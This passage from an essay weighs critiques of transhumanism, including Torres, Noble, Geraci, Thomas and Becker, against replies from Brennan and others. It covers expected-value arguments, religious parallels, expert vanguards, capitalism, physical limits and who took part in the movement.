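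Torres also worries that an enormous imagined good could justify almost any means. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. If so, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save 10¹⁸ expected lives, over a hundred million times the number of people alive now. The 1.3 billion people in severe poverty are a negligible number by comparison. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky, who was asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that enough should survive to form "a viable reproductive population", because there would then still be a chance of reaching the stars.

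Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements generally treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve rather than guides to action. People who work on AI safety mostly think the danger is large and near, so on this account they disagree with Torres about facts. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years has reason to prevent it without considering 10⁵⁸ future people. Brennan adds that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, which governments could hardly enforce against an unwilling country without some threat of force.

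That is a good account of why people join the field, but Brennan goes too far in writing that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." On Bostrom's figures, two people who agree about every fact could still differ by a factor of nearly ten million on how long a delay to accept for more safety, depending on whether they count possible future people.

### Salvation by technology

Torres describes transhumanism as a secular religion that some twentieth-century atheists invented because their lives lacked meaning. In this account, people build their own heaven, cryonics provides resurrection, a friendly AGI is the god and an unfriendly AGI is the demon.

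The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western enthusiasm for technology grew out of Christianity. From the early Middle Ages, some monks and scholars came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost in the Fall. Noble traced this hope through Francis Bacon to the engineers of the space programme, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering.

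In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, found that popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Writers of both feel alienated from the present world and expect a new one, which people will enter in purified bodies. In the modern books, the new world is a universe full of computation and the purified body is a machine.

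Bacon is an ancestor who can be used to support opposite conclusions. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, reports that Max More proposed replacing the "terribly outdated Christian calendar" with one that starts from the publication of Bacon's *Novum Organum* in 1620. More wanted to honour a founder of scientific method. But Bacon ended that book with a Christian hope, writing that man had lost both his innocence and his dominion over nature in the Fall, and that the arts and sciences could partly restore his dominion.

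More's main defence was that faith relies on an outside power, while transhumanists rely on effort and criticism. Brennan adds that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and accepts calling that a religion if the word covers any community that works for a better world. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, by another effective altruist, applies the critics' method to the critics themselves, arguing that their attacks on millenarianism echo theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. If religious ancestry discredited an idea, it would therefore count against the critics' ideas as well.

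The origins of transhumanist ideas do not show whether ageing is curable. Geraci's pattern is more useful as a warning about bias, because people who badly want a new world may accept weak evidence that it is near. Some of the movement's forecasts justify the warning, such as Goertzel's prediction of a singularity by 2016. But Yudkowsky gave up a comforting belief about superintelligence when he decided that his argument for it was wrong.

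Farman instead finds the religious element in the idea that the universe has a purpose. Huxley's self-aware universe is one example, and Kurzweil's expectation that "dumb" matter will turn into intelligence is another. In both, humans help fulfil a destiny larger than themselves. This reading fits Kurzweil, Moravec and Sutton well, but not Bostrom's case for enhancement, which rests on what would be good for the people who choose it. Farman's reading also separates the successor view from humanism better than a comparison with heaven does, because humanists deny that any such destiny exists.

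### Experts, elites and institutions

The political theorists object less to what transhumanists hope for than to who would bring it about. Bell and Taillandier find that transhumanists across the political spectrum put biology before institutions and give the leading role to a vanguard of scientists, entrepreneurs or, eventually, machines.

Haldane argued in *Daedalus* that biology might come first. Politicians had always had to fit institutions to human nature, but he thought selective breeding might one day "change character as quickly as institutions". Critics reply that many problems do not come from a shortage of ability. Jaiswal argues that hunger and war persist because people fail to cooperate. David Pearce, whom Thomas quotes, held nearly the opposite view, that only "hi-tech solutions" could end suffering and compassion was not enough.

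The history of smallpox suggests that both are partly right. Compassion could not have ended the disease without a vaccine. But doctors had a vaccine from 1796, and the last natural case occurred only in 1977, after governments had cooperated for years in a worldwide campaign. A treatment for ageing would need the same kind of institutions to reach everyone.

The charge of vanguardism fits some writers much better than others. Bernal imagined scientists managing everyone else as a human zoo. Bostrom wanted governments to ensure that "the right experts are selected, listened to, and understood". He also thought a superintelligent world authority could serve all the parties with a say in building it, which leaves open who gets a say. Bell and Taillandier observe that he favoured continuity in the distribution of wealth and power during the transition to advanced AI, which would largely preserve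 the present international order.

The Extropians are a harder case, because they rejected rulers altogether. More described their politics in 1990 as "a politics of individual behaviour", and Tom W. Bell hoped to found Extropia in international waters. But according to Bell and Taillandier, More also thought at the time that economic success reflected moral superiority. A society without a government can still have an elite, with few ways to restrain it.

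Bostrom's best defence is that some decisions need experts, because a majority vote cannot establish whether a machine is safe. But people can vote on how much danger they are willing to accept and who should benefit, and a self-appointed vanguard would take those decisions away from everyone else.

### Capitalism and the engineer's view of life

Thomas judges transhumanists by their own standards. More and Natasha Vita-More had claimed that the movement needs inclusivity, plurality and constant questioning of what people know. Thomas argues that none of these can survive if technology develops under advanced capitalism, and he has a term for each failure:

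- *Data totalitarianism* makes it implausible that people would go on questioning what they know.
- *Transcendent conformity* threatens plurality.
- *Systemic dehumanisation* makes inclusion unlikely.

Transhumanists often answer worries about enhancement by appealing to individual choice. Thomas argues that this ignores the conditions under which people choose. Suppose a safe drug improves concentration, and an employer begins to prefer staff who take it. Workers remain free to refuse, but those who do may lose their jobs, so most take it and become more alike.

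Hughes would agree with much of this and propose labour laws and public health care in response. Thomas goes further, because he thinks transhumanists and capitalists share an instrumental way of thinking that treats life as an engineering problem. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* similarly criticizes "up-wing" thinkers such as FM-2030 for hoping that technology would free them from political and ethical disputes altogether.

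The forerunners complicate Thomas's explanation. Bernal wanted to abolish capitalism, yet he treated the body as a piece of engineering as thoroughly as anyone did. That habit may come from science and medicine as much as from markets. This objection doesn't affect Thomas's argument about pressure at work, which concerns what employers would do with an enhancement, not where the wish for one came from.

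### Becker on what is possible

The astrophysicist Adam Becker attacks the visions more directly in *More Everything Forever* (2025), arguing that many of them will not happen. His clearest example is Mars, where the soil is toxic and the thin air gives little protection from radiation. Even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Earth would be a better place to live. He also argues that every exponential trend ends. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, and the Sun gives out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in roughly a thousand years.

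That limit rules out endless growth, but a thousand years leaves plenty of time for most of what transhumanists wanted. It also does not show whether progress will stop before or after a machine surpasses human intelligence. Becker was sceptical about superintelligence too, and that part of his case has held up less well than the part about Mars. By September 2026, Amodei was reporting that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He runs a company that sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, and faster programming would not show that anyone can upload a mind. Some of the visions could be achieved without the others, since a drug that slows ageing requires neither a city on Mars nor a singularity.

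Becker also thinks the visions suit the billionaires who promote them, because if technology will solve every problem, making more of it looks like a public service. This self-interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it does not apply to most of the early Extropians, who had very little to sell.

### Who took part

Good figures on the membership are scarce. In her Lancaster University doctoral thesis, *Imagining Techno-Transcendence*, Hoyle (2024) describes the people who attend transhumanist events as predominantly white, middle-aged men. She had planned to record the sex, race and age of those present at several American events, but the events were cancelled because of the pandemic, so she had no count to support her description. It agrees with what Hughes wrote in 2001 about the movement's origins. The main evidence on members' politics is still More's recollection that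 libertarians were common in the 1990s. Many leading figures were atheists, but the Mormon affiliates show that not all members were.

There were always exceptions. Farman mentions the inventor Martine Rothblatt, who connects transhumanism with being transgender, and proposals for a Black transhuman liberation theology. These cases show that the ideas can appeal to other people, but not how often they do.

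Hoyle argues that the imbalance affects the visions themselves. Transhumanists often present the future as a place where sex and race will no longer matter, but the heroes they imagine still look like white, able-bodied men. The imbalance does not make their arguments false, and Yudkowsky's case for curing a 95-year-old is as good for women as for men. But it may affect which problems they write about, because people tend to notice their own. Thomas observes that transhumanists have written less about well-being than about longevity and intelligence, and people who spend their days caring for others might have set different priorities.

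Disabled people may have the most at stake. Hoyle finds that transhumanists treat the able body as the standard for everyone, while Brennan points out that many disabled people would die without technology such as ventilators. Both can be right, because a woman who depends on a ventilator may want a better one but not want an engineer to decide what else about her needs fixing.
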